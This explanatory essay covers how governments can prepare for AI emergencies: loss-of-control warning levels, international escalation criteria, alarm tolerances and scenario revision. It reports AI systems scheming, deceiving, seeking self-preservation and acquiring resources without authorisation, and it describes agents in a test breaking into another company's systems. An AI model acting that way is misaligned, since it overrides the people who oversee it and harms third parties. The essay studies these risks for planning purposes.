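A government that has chosen measures in advance still needs to know when to use them. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that could signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. It proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

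The number and kind of documented cases determine the warning level:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in everyday use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several cases in everyday use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread cases, three or more indicators at once, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
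| 5 | Control has failed, corrections don't work, and harm is on a large scale |

These levels differ from Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control, which grade how bad the outcome is. A planner could use the institute's levels to decide how much of a tier's plan to activate. At level 2, for instance, a government might name the official in charge, and at level 3 it might rehearse cutting off a data centre. The institute left concrete countermeasures to later publications, so governments would have to write these steps themselves. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that the trigger is AI systems' behaviour rather than their capabilities.

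The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments and in everyday use, which by its definitions puts the world at level 2 or higher. The higher levels are harder to apply. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma says that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, but the definition of level 4 does not mention reversibility.

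The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is hard to assign to a single level. The agents were taking part in a test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into another company's systems, which suggests level 4 if the damage counts as measurable harm. OpenAI was able to contain them, so by Verma's explanation the level would be no higher than 3. Officials who had attached a different response to each level could have spent the first day arguing about which level applied.

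### When to involve other countries

Some incidents are too large or spread too widely for one government. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when to involve others, including the severity and root-cause tests mentioned earlier. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
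3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a copy of the model get out, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

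The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. A "yes" to the third question leads to escalation at once, even if nobody has been hurt. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. By contrast, as Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53, the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical incident only after death, injury or property damage.

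When applied to ten incidents, the criteria led to escalation in five, an alert in two and a discard in three. They worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code for espionage.

They worked less well for harm spread across many people. In one of the ten incidents, people used Grok, an AI model, to create sexualised images of people without their consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak. The paper reports that this case passed the severity test once assessors grouped the images together, but also that it never reached the required level in any single category of harm. The two statements can't both be right as written, so the escalation seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement.

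Deciding when to escalate is also difficult when harm is continuous. OpenAI disclosed that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that number alone triggers escalation, the response never ends, and if it doesn't, officials may never look at the problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10% above the current level, officials would act when the weekly figure passed 550,000.

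The comparison has to use a fixed baseline. If officials compared each month only with the month before, a steady rise of 5% a month would never trigger the alarm, even though the number of people affected would grow by 80% in a year.

### False alarms and missed signals

Most alarms about a rare event will be false, even with a good warning system. Suppose an office reviews the evidence every week, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each time. Real emergencies happen once a century on average, and the office catches 90% of them. Over a century it would raise about 104 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

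An automatic response to every alarm would then be justified only if, in a real emergency, it prevented a loss about 117 times as large as the loss each response causes. A telephone call to the AI company easily meets this condition, but shutting down a country's data centres might not. Officials should therefore begin with reversible steps that cause little disruption, and require stronger evidence for drastic ones. They should also agree in advance on what would end an alarm, because an official who cancels one too early will get the blame.

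Missed signals often have a simpler cause: the people who see the danger don't report it. AI developers usually see it first and have the least incentive to tell anyone. In one of the ten incidents, a school shooting, OpenAI's internal systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations beforehand, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The criteria excluded the case because AI had not caused the shooting, even though it might have given a warning.

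In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used scenarios to look for gaps of this kind in the US government. For each scenario, they asked how officials would detect and respond to the threat, and what those officials lacked. In their loss-of-control scenario, a new system alarms some employees of an AI company, but they don't know whom to contact. The paper therefore recommends a hotline staffed by AI security experts, regular government interviews with employees, and auditors based inside the companies. It also calls for plans with clear triggers and regular drills to test them.

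### Retiring a scenario

A scenario can go out of date when one of its assumptions becomes false, or when one comes true and the scenario no longer describes the main danger. The hospital scenario at the start assumes that criminals steal an AI model. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), estimates that the best downloadable models are about six months behind the best closed ones. On that basis, he thinks a downloadable model could match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Criminals would then not need to steal one. The planner should replace the assumption about theft and review the measures that depend on it, since better security at the developer would no longer prevent the attack.

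The release of such a model is a good **signpost**, meaning an observable event, chosen in advance, that shows a scenario has become more or less likely. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revise their scenarios and ratings whenever an agreed signpost occurs. They cite the 15 American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, which still influenced the list of national capabilities long after the threats had changed.

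Planners can revise a scenario without discarding all of it. The 2024 loss-of-control story by Wasil and colleagues assumes that most people are excited about AI's economic potential, which looks dated in late 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have urged a slowdown. But its depiction of employees who don't know whom to call is as useful to planners as before. A revised set of scenarios should record the date and reason for each change, so that readers don't mistake an old assumption for a current one.

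### Current use: governments and universities

Most published plans deal with one kind of threat. In October 2025, RAND argued for planning a response to a loss of control and gave governments an outline to start from. Mengesha and colleagues credit RAND's work with covering that threat in depth but point out that it doesn't cover the others. A government could use it to fill in the plan for one tier.

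In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" on AI-enabled terrorism. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has happened and work out what caused it. Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that the aim was to prevent a major attack or, if one happens, to help people respond sensibly so that it doesn't happen again. The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, which is the low threshold in some AI laws.

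Casper expects such an attack to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or a model that anyone can download. Developers face different decisions in each case. The developer of a closed model can leave dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor its users. State-of-the-art refusal training takes more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips, so a company has to plan for it well before release. A downloadable model is much harder to protect, because users can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says that Hugging Face already hosts about 15,000 models altered in this way. The important decision for a downloadable model comes before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

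He gives no probability or date for an attack. He says that something will eventually happen and that there are credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now". These claims are a reason to prepare soon, but hardly any outcome could prove them wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much AI helps terrorists. Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* summarises an article that found limited evidence that AI significantly improves what terrorists can do. The article argues that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. But chatbots are now cheap and easy to use, so this preference may not keep terrorists from using AI.

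Later evidence points towards more use of AI by terrorists. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, who said the group had used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. The article also reports that on 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. Attackers with a viable plan would still have to obtain materials and avoid the police, and according to the article, no known case amounts to an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. The findings give planners more reason to assume that terrorists will try to use AI, but are weaker evidence of how many people they could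 kill.

### Current use: AI companies

AI companies also rehearse for disasters, though outsiders know little about how. Curi reported for Axios on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event (*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, 2026). According to Ya Libnan's republished version, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

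Axios's more striking claims come from unnamed people in the industry, including the earlier prediction of a major event within six to twelve months and the companies' reported assumption that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI after the midterm elections. Readers can't tell how many people Axios spoke to, what those people knew, or whether they all meant the same thing by "major event", so planners shouldn't use the prediction to assign a probability to a tier.

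The companies reportedly study worst cases but concentrate on educating members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. Legislators will need technical advice in a crisis, but a company whose model had caused the damage would have a stake in their decisions. Lobbying also does not restore electricity or payments, so a government that wants its hospitals, banks and power companies to be ready will have to organise exercises with them itself.
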